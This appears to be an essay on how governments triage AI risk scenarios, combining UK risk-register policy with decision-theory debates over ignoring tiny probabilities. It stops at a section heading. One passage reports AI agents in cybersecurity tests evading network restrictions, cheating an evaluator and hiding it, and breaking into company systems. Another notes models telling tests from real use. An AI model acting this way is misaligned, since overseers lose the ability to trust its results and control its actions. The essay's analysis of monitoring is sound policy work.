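# Deciding which AI risk scenarios to dismiss and which to keep monitoring

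## What it means to dismiss a risk scenario, and what it means to monitor it

Governments, AI companies and researchers have to decide how much effort to put into AI threats that may never arrive. Some harms from AI, such as scams that use AI-generated content, already happen, but informed people disagree about whether others that have never happened could. No organisation has the money or staff to prepare for every scenario, so each has to dismiss some, monitor others with little effort, and prepare seriously for a few. This sorting is called triage, a term from medicine.

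The UK government faced one such choice in February 2026. A member of Parliament asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include AI "loss of control", meaning scenarios in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A risk register is an organisation's list of the risks it plans for, usually with scores for likelihood and impact. *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) describes the national register as the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the register already mentioned AI as a long-term challenge and that another department's AI risk register covered loss of control. He did not say whether the next national register would include it.

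### Three options and what they cost

Dismissing a scenario means spending nothing more on it, not even to watch for signs that it is becoming more likely. Dismissal has no immediate downside, but the harm itself may occur later. A scenario left off one list has not been dismissed if another office is still watching it. According to Jarvis, this was the case for loss of control in February.

Monitoring a scenario means using modest resources to watch for signs of it, without yet funding measures to prevent it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, does much of this work. In a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra described the institute's job as building an evidence base on emerging AI risks, including loss of control. Such work mostly requires paid staff, computing time and the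 attention of officials.

People can monitor a risk only after somebody has identified it. Horizon scanning is the regular search for early signs of risks that are not yet on the register. A scanner who finds something hands it on to be dismissed, monitored or prepared for.

Preparing for a risk means paying for measures that make the harm less likely or less severe, which costs more than monitoring. The Cabinet Office, in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), listed about £1 billion of health protection measures and another £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres to address pandemics and other biological threats. The Alignment Project, a consortium through which the AI Security Institute supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, has up to £27 million to give out, roughly a hundredth of that total. Even that £27 million is hard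 to classify as monitoring, since research into making AI systems safe is an early form of prevention.

Real budgets can also combine watching with preparing. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced a single £500 million package that covers both (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The watching consists of testing frontier AI, and the preparing consists of AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Preparing can also bring losses that never appear in a budget. A government that keeps AI systems out of power grids and hospitals as a precaution gives up whatever good they would have done there.

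A scenario can move from one option to another. Eight months after Jarvis's answer, the Cabinet Office reported new work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It also said it would explore whether a planned cyber security law should protect essential services against loss of control. This was a step from watching towards preparing, though ministers had not yet settled the details.

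### Expected loss

People usually compare scenarios that differ in both likelihood and severity by their expected loss, which is the probability of a scenario multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability applies to a stated period, which matters because a 1% chance each year comes to nearly 10% over a decade.

An improbable scenario can still have a large expected loss, which is the basic reason not to dismiss it for its improbability alone. In an invented example, a flood has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years and would cost £2 billion, so its expected loss is £200 million. A runaway failure of AI systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance over the same period and would cost £500 billion. Its expected loss is £500 million, two and a half times that of the flood, although the flood is a hundred times as likely.

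Whether a precaution is worth buying depends on how much expected loss it removes, which depends on the probability of the event. Suppose that £100 million of precautions would halve the chance of the AI failure. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, they remove £250 million of expected loss and are worth the price. If it is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only £50 million, so halving it saves £25 million, less than the precautions cost. Flood planners have long records from which to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, but the probability of an event that has never happened is a matter of judgement, and two careful people can easily differ by a factor of ten.

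That gap is where monitoring earns its place. If £5 million of watching would show which of the two figures is nearer the truth, it could save the planners from a £100 million mistake in one direction or a much larger one in the other. (Decision theorists call this gain the value of information.)

The multiplication also lets someone give any scenario, however far-fetched, a bigger expected loss than the flood by imagining a large enough harm. One proposed remedy is a de minimis threshold, a probability below which planners ignore a risk however large the harm would be.

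### Two ways of getting it wrong

A planner can err by dismissing a scenario that later happens or by spending money, attention and credibility on one that never could have happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a related "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. That dilemma is about when to act on a risk. The choice between dismissing and monitoring comes before it, because a government that has dismissed a scenario is not waiting for data on it.

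Lost credibility is the least obvious harm from misjudging a risk. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the UK's domestic security service MI5, raised the possibility of autonomous AI systems that evade human control. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, he first mentioned "the risk of hype and scaremongering" and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", then added that it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". His remarks address both the error of exaggerating a risk and the error of ignoring it. A security chief needs people to believe the next warning, and McCallum was plainly trying to preserve that trust.

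The errors also differ in how they come to light. Everyone finds out when a dismissed scenario happens. It is harder to tell that a government has prepared for something impossible, because nothing happens, which is also true of successful prevention and, in most years, of a real but unlikely threat. Critics therefore can't easily show that the money was wasted, and the dispute over the spending can continue indefinitely. Dismissing a scenario also ends the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake in time.

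Planners cannot monitor every scenario, because the number of imaginable scenarios has no limit and watching one takes time from watching others. Monitoring also protects only against threats that give some warning, and only when somebody is ready to act on it. AI may make both conditions hard to meet. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident with AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are built to handle. Monitoring is therefore less useful for a system that can recognise when it is being watched, and a threat that leaves only hours to respond, than for a rising river.

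### Three meanings of "impossible"

People who want to drop a scenario often call it impossible. They may mean any of three things, and each supports a different decision.

People who dismiss a scenario may mean that a physical argument rules it out. For example, someone might fear an AI system whose copies in London and Sydney react to each other with no delay. This cannot happen, however much AI progresses, because no signal travels faster than light. If the argument is sound, there is nothing to monitor, and dismissal is the right choice however terrible the imagined result. But the argument has to address the scenario in question, and no such argument rules out an AI system ignoring an instruction, because nothing in physics prevents it.

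More often, people who dismiss a scenario mean that it is extremely unlikely. That is an estimate of probability, and to get the expected loss it still has to be multiplied by the damage the scenario would cause. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a total failure of the electricity network as "highly unlikely" but "still possible". Because the damage would be catastrophic, British planners keep it on the list and advise critical sites to maintain backup generators.

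Finally, dismissing a scenario can mean that nobody has seriously looked into it. A member of parliament in Singapore asked whether the government had studied the possibility of sentient AI developing in the country's networks, and what safeguards it had against a rogue one. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that there was no evidence that today's AI systems are sentient, and that the government had not conducted studies specifically on the subject. It did not call the scenario impossible, and there may be good reasons to give such a study low priority. But how much a lack of evidence counts against a scenario depends on how thoroughly people have searched, and without a search it counts for very little.

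A true statement about what AI systems cannot do may soon become false. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. They also reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up.

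The incident ended, and it does not prove that worse will follow. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Being unable to say how likely a scenario is does not support dismissing it, as a finding that it is unlikely would.

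### What makes triage principled

Triage is principled when planners state their rule in advance, apply it to all scenarios alike, and allow dismissed scenarios to return to the list. Stating the rule in advance stops planners from adjusting it once they see which scenarios it would let in. Applying it evenly means asking the same questions about embarrassing scenarios as about respectable ones. Dismissed scenarios must be able to return because the evidence changes, and it changes faster for AI than for most things.

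In the July 2026 edition of the UK register, the Cabinet Office added seven risks and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, explaining that the UK had reduced its reliance on Russian gas. That explanation also shows what would have to change for the risk to be added back. One of the additions, "digital resilience failure", drew on lessons from the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Reconsidering a risk only after such an event is late, though better than never reconsidering it.

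A rule also needs a fixed description of the scenario, which is difficult to settle for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN panel uses it for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The events of summer 2026 do not meet the stricter definition, because they ended. Whether they meet the looser one depends largely on what "reliably" means. When a member of Parliament asked how the UK's technology department defined loss of control, and whether other departments shared the definition, the minister described research programmes but gave no definition, according to the reply published on Parallel Parliament.

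Ad hoc triage relies on things that have little to do with probability or harm, such as whether a scenario sounds absurd. Resemblance to a film is weak evidence in either direction, because film-makers choose stories for drama, yet it can make an official reluctant to be seen working on the scenario. Lack of precedent is a better reason to dismiss a scenario, but only where the event has had many chances to occur. Centuries without a certain kind of flood are much stronger evidence than a few years without a certain kind of AI failure, particularly when this year's systems can do things that last year's could not. British planners already accept that a lack of precedent can be weak evidence when it comes to disease. They prepare for a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet identified, because pandemics as a class have happened often enough to justify it.

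A scenario can also drop out because no department is responsible for it. Each office assumes that another is handling it, so the scenario is in effect dismissed, with no recorded reason that anyone could later re-examine. It can be hard to tell from outside whether this has happened. In February 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan was asked what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government, and his answer, as published by Parallel Parliament, named none. The House of Lords Library had by then identified one, a Central AI Risk Function that the technology department set up in 2023 to coordinate work on AI risks with the AI Security Institute. At the end of November the Prime Minister created a cabinet committee on AI and said he would chair it.

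## The proposal to treat small probabilities as zero

The simplest rule for deciding which scenarios to drop is a de minimis threshold, below which probabilities are treated as zero. Philosophers and mathematicians have argued about it for three centuries, mostly using examples of games of chance and hypothetical robberies. Their arguments show what would happen if a government applied such a rule to AI.

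### The St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the original problem in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. In the standard version of his game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the game ends on flip *n* is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so every possible length of game adds exactly $1 to the expected winnings:

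(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum has no limit, so someone who maximises expected money should pay any finite price to play, even though the game pays $4 or less three times out of four.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) quotes Nicolaus Bernoulli's answer, that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls" even when they add a great deal to the expectation. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a recent essay defending the idea, dates this answer to 1714. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli instead answered that each extra dollar matters less to a person who already has many. That works for money, but the puzzle returns if the prize keeps its value as it accumulates, such as days of life.

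In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for his money and promises to repay him by magic with a thousand quadrillion happy days. Pascal is almost certain the stranger is lying, but if he gives the promise any probability above zero, the stranger can keep raising the reward until paying has the higher expected value. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) turns the promise into a threat. The stranger demands a wallet and says that unless he gets it, he will order a nuclear strike that kills billions. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he can and will do it, the expected result of refusing is several deaths, which is worse than losing a wallet. Lowering the probability to one in a hundred billion doesn't solve the problem, because the victim can then be asked to also count the animals, the survivors' suffering and the people who would never be born.

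Philosophers call the underlying principle fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it as the claim that, for any finite benefit and any probability above zero, however small, that probability of some larger benefit is better than the certainty of the smaller one. A gamble with probability *p* of a benefit *U* has an expected value of *p* × *U*, which exceeds a guaranteed benefit *u* whenever *U* is greater than *u*/*p*. If *p* is one in a trillion, *U* has to be more than a trillion times *u*. Unless there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, some *U* will always be large enough.

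The same holds for harms, so without a limit on the size of the loss, whoever describes the biggest catastrophe ends up determining the budget. Evidence that the catastrophe is unlikely makes little difference, because a larger claimed harm can offset a lower probability.

Fanaticism is nevertheless hard to reject without creating other problems. Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion. Taking the chance is obviously better, and so is then trading it for a 99.9998% chance of saving 10 billion times as many. Each trade slightly lowers the probability of success and enormously increases the number of lives at stake, but a long enough series of them ends with a minuscule chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has one of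 three awkward results. A reckless theory implies taking the last gamble, a timid theory implies refusing one of the good trades along the way, and any other theory violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A de minimis threshold is a timid approach that tries to set a sensible probability below which to refuse such trades.

### Monton's rule and his defence of it

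Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, revived Bernoulli's proposal and named it Nicolausian discounting. His rule is to discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the utilities attached to them, where "utility" means how good or bad an outcome is. Smith gives a formal version. First, list the possible outcomes of an action and strike out those with a probability below the threshold *t*. Then recalculate the probabilities of the others on the assumption that none of the deleted outcomes happens, and work out the expected utility as usual:

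value of action A = sum over outcomes O of Pr(O | A and φ) × u(O)

Here φ is the statement that no outcome with a probability below *t* occurs. If *t* is 1 in 100,000, a £500 billion AI failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance keeps its full expected loss of £500 million. If its chance is 1 in 200,000, ordinary multiplication gives an expected loss of £2.5 million, while Monton's rule gives zero.

One of Monton's arguments is that people live only once. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* illustrates it with a choice between a guaranteed 990 and a gamble that pays a million with probability 0.001 and otherwise loses 10. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, 990.01. Someone who could take it millions of times should do so, because the rare wins would make up for the losses. Someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose 10. This argument suits an individual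 better than a government, which makes thousands of risky decisions and can offset losses on one with gains on another. The argument is somewhat stronger for catastrophes that a country, or humanity, could suffer only once, but having only one chance is also a reason not to ignore them, since nobody gets a second try if one happens.

Monton also argues that our smallest probabilities are "amorphous". Nobody can assign careful figures to the huge number of remote possibilities involved in any choice, so he thinks it best to leave them all out. He adds that people should prefer decisions they would not have to reverse if a probability changed very slightly.

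Proposals for where to put the threshold vary widely. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which sensible people of that age did not worry about. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same century, got 1 in 144,768 by comparing the chances that men aged 47 and 37 would die within a day. Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold, within reason. He would pay $50 to play the St. Petersburg game, which means counting its first fifty possible endings and ignoring the rest. This puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, some 200 billion times lower than Buffon's.

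Professional risk managers also have difficulty deciding where to set the threshold. Some propose a single number for every context, while others tie it to the background risk people already run in daily life. Critics such as the philosophers Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object that background risk varies with time and place, and that people do not always ignore it. Institutions still use cut-offs, for example in the UK's national risk register.

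Wherever the threshold is set, a probability just above it still counts in full. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a mugger whose threat has a 1 in 99,999 chance of being true can still demand any sum by naming a large enough harm. Kosonen concludes that no threshold rules out every objectionable choice without also ruling out some acceptable ones. Making the threshold vague, or shrinking probabilities gradually as they approach it, makes the cutoff less abrupt, but a probability well above the threshold can still be multiplied by a harm of any size.

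### The splitting problem

A more practical difficulty is that a scenario's probability depends on how detailed its description is. The same £500 billion AI failure, with a 1 in 1,000 chance over the next five years, is well above a threshold of 1 in 100,000 and so stays on the list.

The same scenario can be split into more detailed variants. The system could come from any of ten developers, the trouble could start in any of the twenty quarters of those five years, and it could first hit any of five kinds of infrastructure, which makes 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 variants. If they are equally likely and only one of them can happen, each has a probability of 1 in a million. That is a tenth of the threshold, so the rule treats the probability of each as zero. Their probabilities still add up to 1 in 1,000, but the planner's calculated expected loss falls from £500 million to zero.

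Smith's example is a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall. One in 10,000 similar houses contains asbestos, which is blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half. The two types are equally harmful. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, the homeowner would take the risk of "asbestos dust" seriously but ignore the risks of "blue asbestos dust" and "brown asbestos dust", which are 1 in 20,000 each.

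Using the most detailed description available would not work, because in enough detail every outcome is improbable, including the harmless ones. Smith points out that one could distinguish millions of mixtures of plaster, wood and concrete dust, each with a probability below the threshold. The rule would then delete every possible outcome and leave nothing to calculate. The least detailed description does not work either, because "something happens" has a probability of 1, so no risk would ever be dropped.

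Repeated risks can be divided in the same way. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. That is below the threshold of 1 in 100,000, so a person who applied the threshold to each crossing would never look. Over seventy years of crossing once a day, their chance of at least one injury would be nearly one in five.

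A risk register with fixed entries hides this problem without solving it, because whoever writes the entries still decides how finely to divide the risks. They can get a scenario dismissed by splitting it into versions that each fall below the threshold, or keep several far-fetched scenarios by pooling them under a heading such as "AI failure" so that their combined probability exceeds it. A threshold therefore gives arbitrary results when planners apply it to arbitrarily described risks.

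### Repairs, and Cibinel's dilemma

Treating outcomes as the same whenever they are equally good or bad solves this problem only if the losses are identical. The 1,000 variants that each cost £500 billion would merge back into one scenario with a probability of 1 in 1,000. But real disasters differ in cost, and if every variant differs from the others by even a pound, they stay separate and the rule treats all their probabilities as zero.

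The rule also has trouble with easy choices. If the chance of winning a lottery is below the threshold, a free ticket is worth exactly as much as no ticket, although the ticket cannot do any harm and might make its owner rich. Decision theorists call this a violation of dominance. One could let the tiny probabilities back in to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this is not enough. With a threshold of 3%, compare two gambles:

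- Gamble A has a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100.
- Gamble B is the same gamble with one improvement: on 1% of occasions it pays $100 where A pays $10. It therefore has a 49% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $100.

The rule deletes the $100 prizes from both gambles and rescales the remaining probabilities. Gamble A is then worth 0.50/0.99 × $10, or about $5.05, and gamble B is worth 0.49/0.98 × $10, or $5.00. A therefore ranks above B, even though B is plainly better, and a tie-breaking rule can't correct this because the two values aren't tied.

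Kosonen then considers ignoring improbable states of the world, such as a particular number coming up, instead of improbable outcomes. This can produce circular preferences. In her example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the chooser ignores any state with a probability below 2%.

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Prospect B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
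| Prospect C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

Between A and B, numbers 1 and 2 have the same results, so they form a single state with a probability of exactly 2%, which is large enough to count. A is therefore worth $20 and beats B. Between B and C, only number 1 favours C, and its 1% probability is treated as zero, so B wins by $10 to $1. Between C and A, numbers 1 and 2 have different results, so they are separate states of 1% each. Both are treated as zero, and C wins by $1 to nothing. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and a planner whose ranking of threats was circular like this could not list them in order.

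Tail discounting deals better with splitting. It orders all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. An outcome stays in if there is a non-negligible chance of something at least as bad and a non-negligible chance of something at least as good. Suppose that the 1,000 variants all do different amounts of damage. Only about the ten worst are ignored, because their combined probability is about 1 in 100,000, and the other 990 or so stay in.

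Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, proposes a similar method that applies half of the threshold probability to each end of the range of outcomes. He keeps the extreme outcomes but limits their values, so the five worst variants would count as no worse than the sixth. He also suggests applying the method to whole policies instead of single choices. Small chances that recur often enough then still count, which would resolve the case of the man crossing the road.

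Even tail discounting leaves people open to a money pump, a series of choices that each look reasonable but together lose money for certain. The weakness appears when winning one gamble gives access to another. In an invented example, 1 person in 100 gets through a draw to a second stage, where they receive £50 and may swap it for a 1 in 10,000 chance of £1 million. At the second stage, someone using a threshold of 1 in 100,000 values that chance at £100 and will swap. Before the draw, though, the same person has only a 1 in a million chance of winning the £1 million, treats that chance as zero, and wants to keep the £50. They would therefore pay a few pence before the draw to remove the option of swapping, even though they could turn the swap down for free.

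Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that even well-designed versions of the proposal have such problems. Some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so anyone who uses Nicolausian discounting needs a procedure for separating the small probabilities that matter from those that don't. According to Cibinel, any such procedure either yields fanatical verdicts as bad as those of ordinary expected value theory or produces cyclic preferences. Cibinel argues that this dilemma also applies to tail discounting and to versions that let the threshold vary with the context.

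*Some thoughts on fanaticism* illustrates how fanaticism can return even when small probabilities are treated as zero. In its example, the threshold is one in a million, and a prospect offers a 1 in 1.5 million chance of ten million units of value and an equal chance of a single unit. Each chance is negligible alone. Pooling them to avoid the splitting problem turns the prospect into a 1.3 in a million chance of about five million units, which beats a guaranteed single unit. Nearly all of that value comes from the ten-million-unit outcome, which the threshold was supposed to exclude. The essay proposes pooling only outcomes of similar size. It concedes that this remedy fails for a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last, but accepts the flaw if objectors need a case that extreme to find a problem.

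That defence is fair for everyday choices but less convincing for AI, where the damage could range from a few million pounds to the death of everyone alive, with no natural point at which to stop pooling.

### Ignoring what would be abnormal

As an alternative, Smith keeps the idea of a negligible risk but does not measure it by probability. He begins with the example of getting painkillers for a friend who has a headache. Most people would drive to the pharmacy, even though the drive carries a slight risk of killing someone. Hardly anyone would enter an innocent person in a lottery with one fatal ticket to get the painkillers, even if the lottery had so many blank tickets that it was less likely to kill than the drive.

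Smith suggests that the two risks differ because a death on the drive would need a special explanation, such as the brakes failing or someone running into the road. The fatal ticket needs no such explanation, since it is as likely to come up as any other. He calls the degree to which an outcome would need special explanation its abnormality, and a risk measured this way a normic risk. Each outcome gets a rank, with 0 for entirely normal outcomes and higher numbers for more abnormal ones. The decision-maker may ignore outcomes above a chosen rank and weighs the rest by probability as usual.

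Splitting cannot make a scenario vanish under this rule. "X or Y" is exactly as abnormal as the more normal of the two:

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y)

If the AI scenario is too normal to ignore, at least one of its 1,000 variants is also too normal to ignore. If no variant needs more explanation than another, they all have the same rank as the whole scenario.

The same formula causes a problem that Smith leaves open. In one example, twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so any failure would be abnormal. By the formula, a collapse is no less abnormal than the failure of a single support, so the rule could permit someone to move in and ignore the possibility of collapse. But if each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has about an 18% chance of collapsing. An AI system that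 is safe only if twenty separate safeguards all work would pose the same problem.

Lundgren and Stefánsson raise three further objections, and Smith replies to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. One is that the rule violates dominance, because it permits the worse of two actions that differ only in an ignored state. Smith says that one could accept this or use ordinary expected utility to break the tie, and notes that the objection applies to every de minimis theory.

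They also object that the rule lets people ignore risks that would be easy to deal with, such as diabetes and an underactive thyroid, which are abnormal but have effective treatments, and Lyme disease, which may have no symptoms at first. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. After a rash or a tick bite, Lyme disease would need less explanation, so it may no longer be ignorable. Without any such sign, he thinks a person planning a holiday is entitled to ignore it. That seems right for the traveller, who will probably notice a rash. It is a weaker answer for a government deciding whether to monitor a risk, because a government that has stopped looking may never find the evidence that the risk should no longer be ignored.

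Their remaining objection is that some abnormal outcomes are too dangerous to ignore, such as high levels of the radioactive gas radon in building materials. Smith replies that if the only evidence is a low average level, a high reading in one batch would not be abnormal, because it would need no special explanation. It would need one if that batch had already tested clean. But he accepts that his rule can exclude terrible outcomes, and defends this. For example, one route to the shops might carry a slightly greater chance of hitting a diplomat's car and so, indirectly, of setting off a nuclear war. He thinks a shopper may ignore that and go by distance and prices.

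When applied to AI, the theory replaces an argument about probabilities with an argument about what is normal. Someone who believes that training often gives AI systems unintended goals will think a system that resists control needs no special explanation, while someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software will think it does. Evidence can narrow this disagreement. After the OpenAI incidents of summer 2026, another incident of the same kind would need less explanation than it would have a few years earlier.

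### When the evidence is too coarse

People may round a small probability down to zero as a policy about which gambles to take, even when they know the probability precisely, or because their evidence cannot distinguish it from zero. Rethink Priorities illustrates the difference with two casinos. At a well-regulated casino, a gambler knows that the roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of stopping on 12. At an unfamiliar one, the wheel might be rigged, so the probability the gambler assigns to any number partly reflects ignorance about the wheel.

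Rethink Priorities finds the second reason easier to defend. A ruler marked only in centimetres can show that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Evidence about rare events is often too coarse in the same way. Monton gives the example of a second mugger, who might turn up later and offer two billion dollars to anyone who still has a wallet. Whether to pay the first mugger, who offers one billion, then depends on whether the chance of the second appearing is above or below something like 1 in 2 billion, and nobody can judge that. The second reason also makes the threshold less arbitrary, since it places the threshold roughly where the evidence stops being informative.

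Most AI scenarios resemble the unfamiliar casino, because nobody knows the odds of a severe loss of control the way a gambler knows the odds of a fair roulette wheel. The argument from coarse evidence therefore applies to them more naturally than the argument about living only once.

Evidence that a probability is very small does not by itself justify rounding it down to zero. Rethink Priorities considers a missile that might deflect an asteroid, where the evidence puts its chance of success somewhere between 0 and 1 in 900 million. Zero is only one of the figures in that range. Rounding down looks reckless here, because launching a missile that fails would waste its price, while not launching one that would have worked would lose the planet. Rethink Priorities suggests letting the consequences of error guide the choice, and acting on a higher figure when one error is much worse than the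 other. It finds rounding down more acceptable when errors in every direction are equally serious, for example if the missile might also fall into the hands of terrorists who want the asteroid to hit.

People can improve coarse evidence about AI by paying for tests and observation. An argument for dismissing a scenario because too little is known about it is therefore also an argument for monitoring it, at least where better evidence is affordable.

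### Why a belief of zero cannot be revised

In both kinds of rounding, the person treats the probability as zero when choosing but still believes it is slightly higher. Physicists similarly leave friction out of a calculation without believing that the surface is perfectly smooth. Setting the belief itself to zero is different and has a permanent effect.

Bayes' rule shows why. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone observes evidence E:

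P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose an official initially puts the probability that a certain kind of AI system will escape control at 1 in a million. Testers then report behaviour that is 1,000 times as likely if the system will escape control as if it won't. This raises the probability to about 1 in 1,000. A second, independent finding of the same strength raises it to about 1 in 2.

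If the official starts at exactly zero, the top line of the formula is P(E | H) × 0, which is zero however strong the evidence is, so the probability stays at zero after both findings. (If the evidence were strictly impossible unless H were true, the bottom line would also be zero and the formula would give no answer.) No report could change this official's mind, so the value of information is zero and they have no reason to monitor the scenario.

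Kosonen also objects to setting probabilities to zero just to escape a paradox. She argues that beliefs should follow the evidence, even when their implications are inconvenient. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that excluding a state distorts every other decision in which it matters. Someone who gives a scenario zero probability will refuse any bet on it, however generous, and should be happy to sell insurance against it for a penny.

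Planners who want to use a threshold should therefore keep the real estimate on file and round it only when they make a choice. This does not fully protect monitoring, because whether to fund it is also a choice. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only after a visible warning sign. The sign has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing, and the catastrophe then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so its overall probability is 1 in a million. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a planner would take the catastrophe into account once the sign had appeared. Until then, the planner treats its probability as zero and sees no benefit in watching for the sign. A strict Nicolausian discounter will not pay even a small sum to watch, and so may never learn that the probability has risen above the threshold. A planner can avoid this by using the threshold only to decide what to prepare for, and choosing what to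 monitor on other grounds.

### Limiting the harm instead

The main alternative keeps small probabilities but limits how good or bad an outcome can count as being. If no outcome can count as worse than some fixed amount *M*, a threat with probability *p* adds at most *p* × *M* to the expected loss, so the mugger can't keep offsetting a low probability with a larger threat. With a ceiling equal to 10 billion deaths, a one-in-a-billion threat counts for at most ten deaths. Ten deaths still outweigh the loss of a wallet, so the ceiling must be low or the probability very small for this approach to give the common-sense answer, which is to refuse the mugger.

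Bounded utility is the orthodox view, since it follows from the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Kosonen objects to its ethical implications. If value has an upper limit, then for some very large number of lives, saving that many for certain is better than a nearly certain chance of saving any larger number, however large. Near the limit, a great many additional happy lives may matter less than one person's headache.

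Leaving value unbounded causes another problem besides fanaticism. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly leaves the expected value of humanity's future undefined, in which case the theory could not rank any real option above any other. Hiller and Hasan defend standard decision theory differently, arguing that for every reward a mugger promises, there are many equally speculative rewards that one might receive by refusing. Where these balance out, in their view, the mugger's offer can be discounted. This may help with threats that someone has made up, but it helps less with a scenario that has some evidence on one side and none on the other.

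### Whether existential risks fall below the threshold

Some people use small-probability discounting to argue that governments and donors can ignore existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Kosonen disagrees, arguing that estimates of such risks over the next century are above any reasonable threshold, according to a *Summary* of her working paper on the far future. Published estimates for AI vary widely, but they are generally well above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

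The splitting problem also supports Kosonen. Extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 is improbable enough to ignore, but extinction by a pandemic this century is not. The simple rule doesn't specify how narrowly to describe an outcome, so it cannot show that existential risks are negligible. Tail discounting does give a definite answer, which is to keep extinction in the calculation. Kosonen thinks there is a real chance of futures worse than extinction, containing more suffering than happiness, and an obvious chance of better ones, so extinction is not in either tail.

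A subtler argument for ignoring these risks is that, although they are large enough to count, any one person's chance of preventing them is too small. Kosonen replies with the example of an asteroid that many defence systems could try to stop, each with a tiny chance of success. Suppose a billion people each have one missile, with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the asteroid. If everyone fires, the chance that at least one missile hits is about 63%. If everyone treats chances below 1 in 100 million as zero, nobody fires. She concludes that people should ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference.

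A reader of the *Summary* objected that this has no good justification for someone who judges actions by their results. Such a person controls only their own missile, and the reader saw no reason why a probability that depends on everyone else's choices should matter to them.

The objection has less force against a government, which can pay for a large share of the effort itself. Kosonen estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut the absolute risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. Her assumptions are deliberately cautious: a 0.1% risk over the next hundred years, a hundredth of which the spending would remove. On the same assumptions, a donor who gives $10,000 reduces the risk by 1 in 10 billion. That is far below a threshold of 1 in 100,000, so the donor's contribution would be treated as having no effect, whereas the reduction from the $1 billion programme would equal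 the threshold.

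## Collider black holes and asteroid impacts: closing a scenario by argument or by observation

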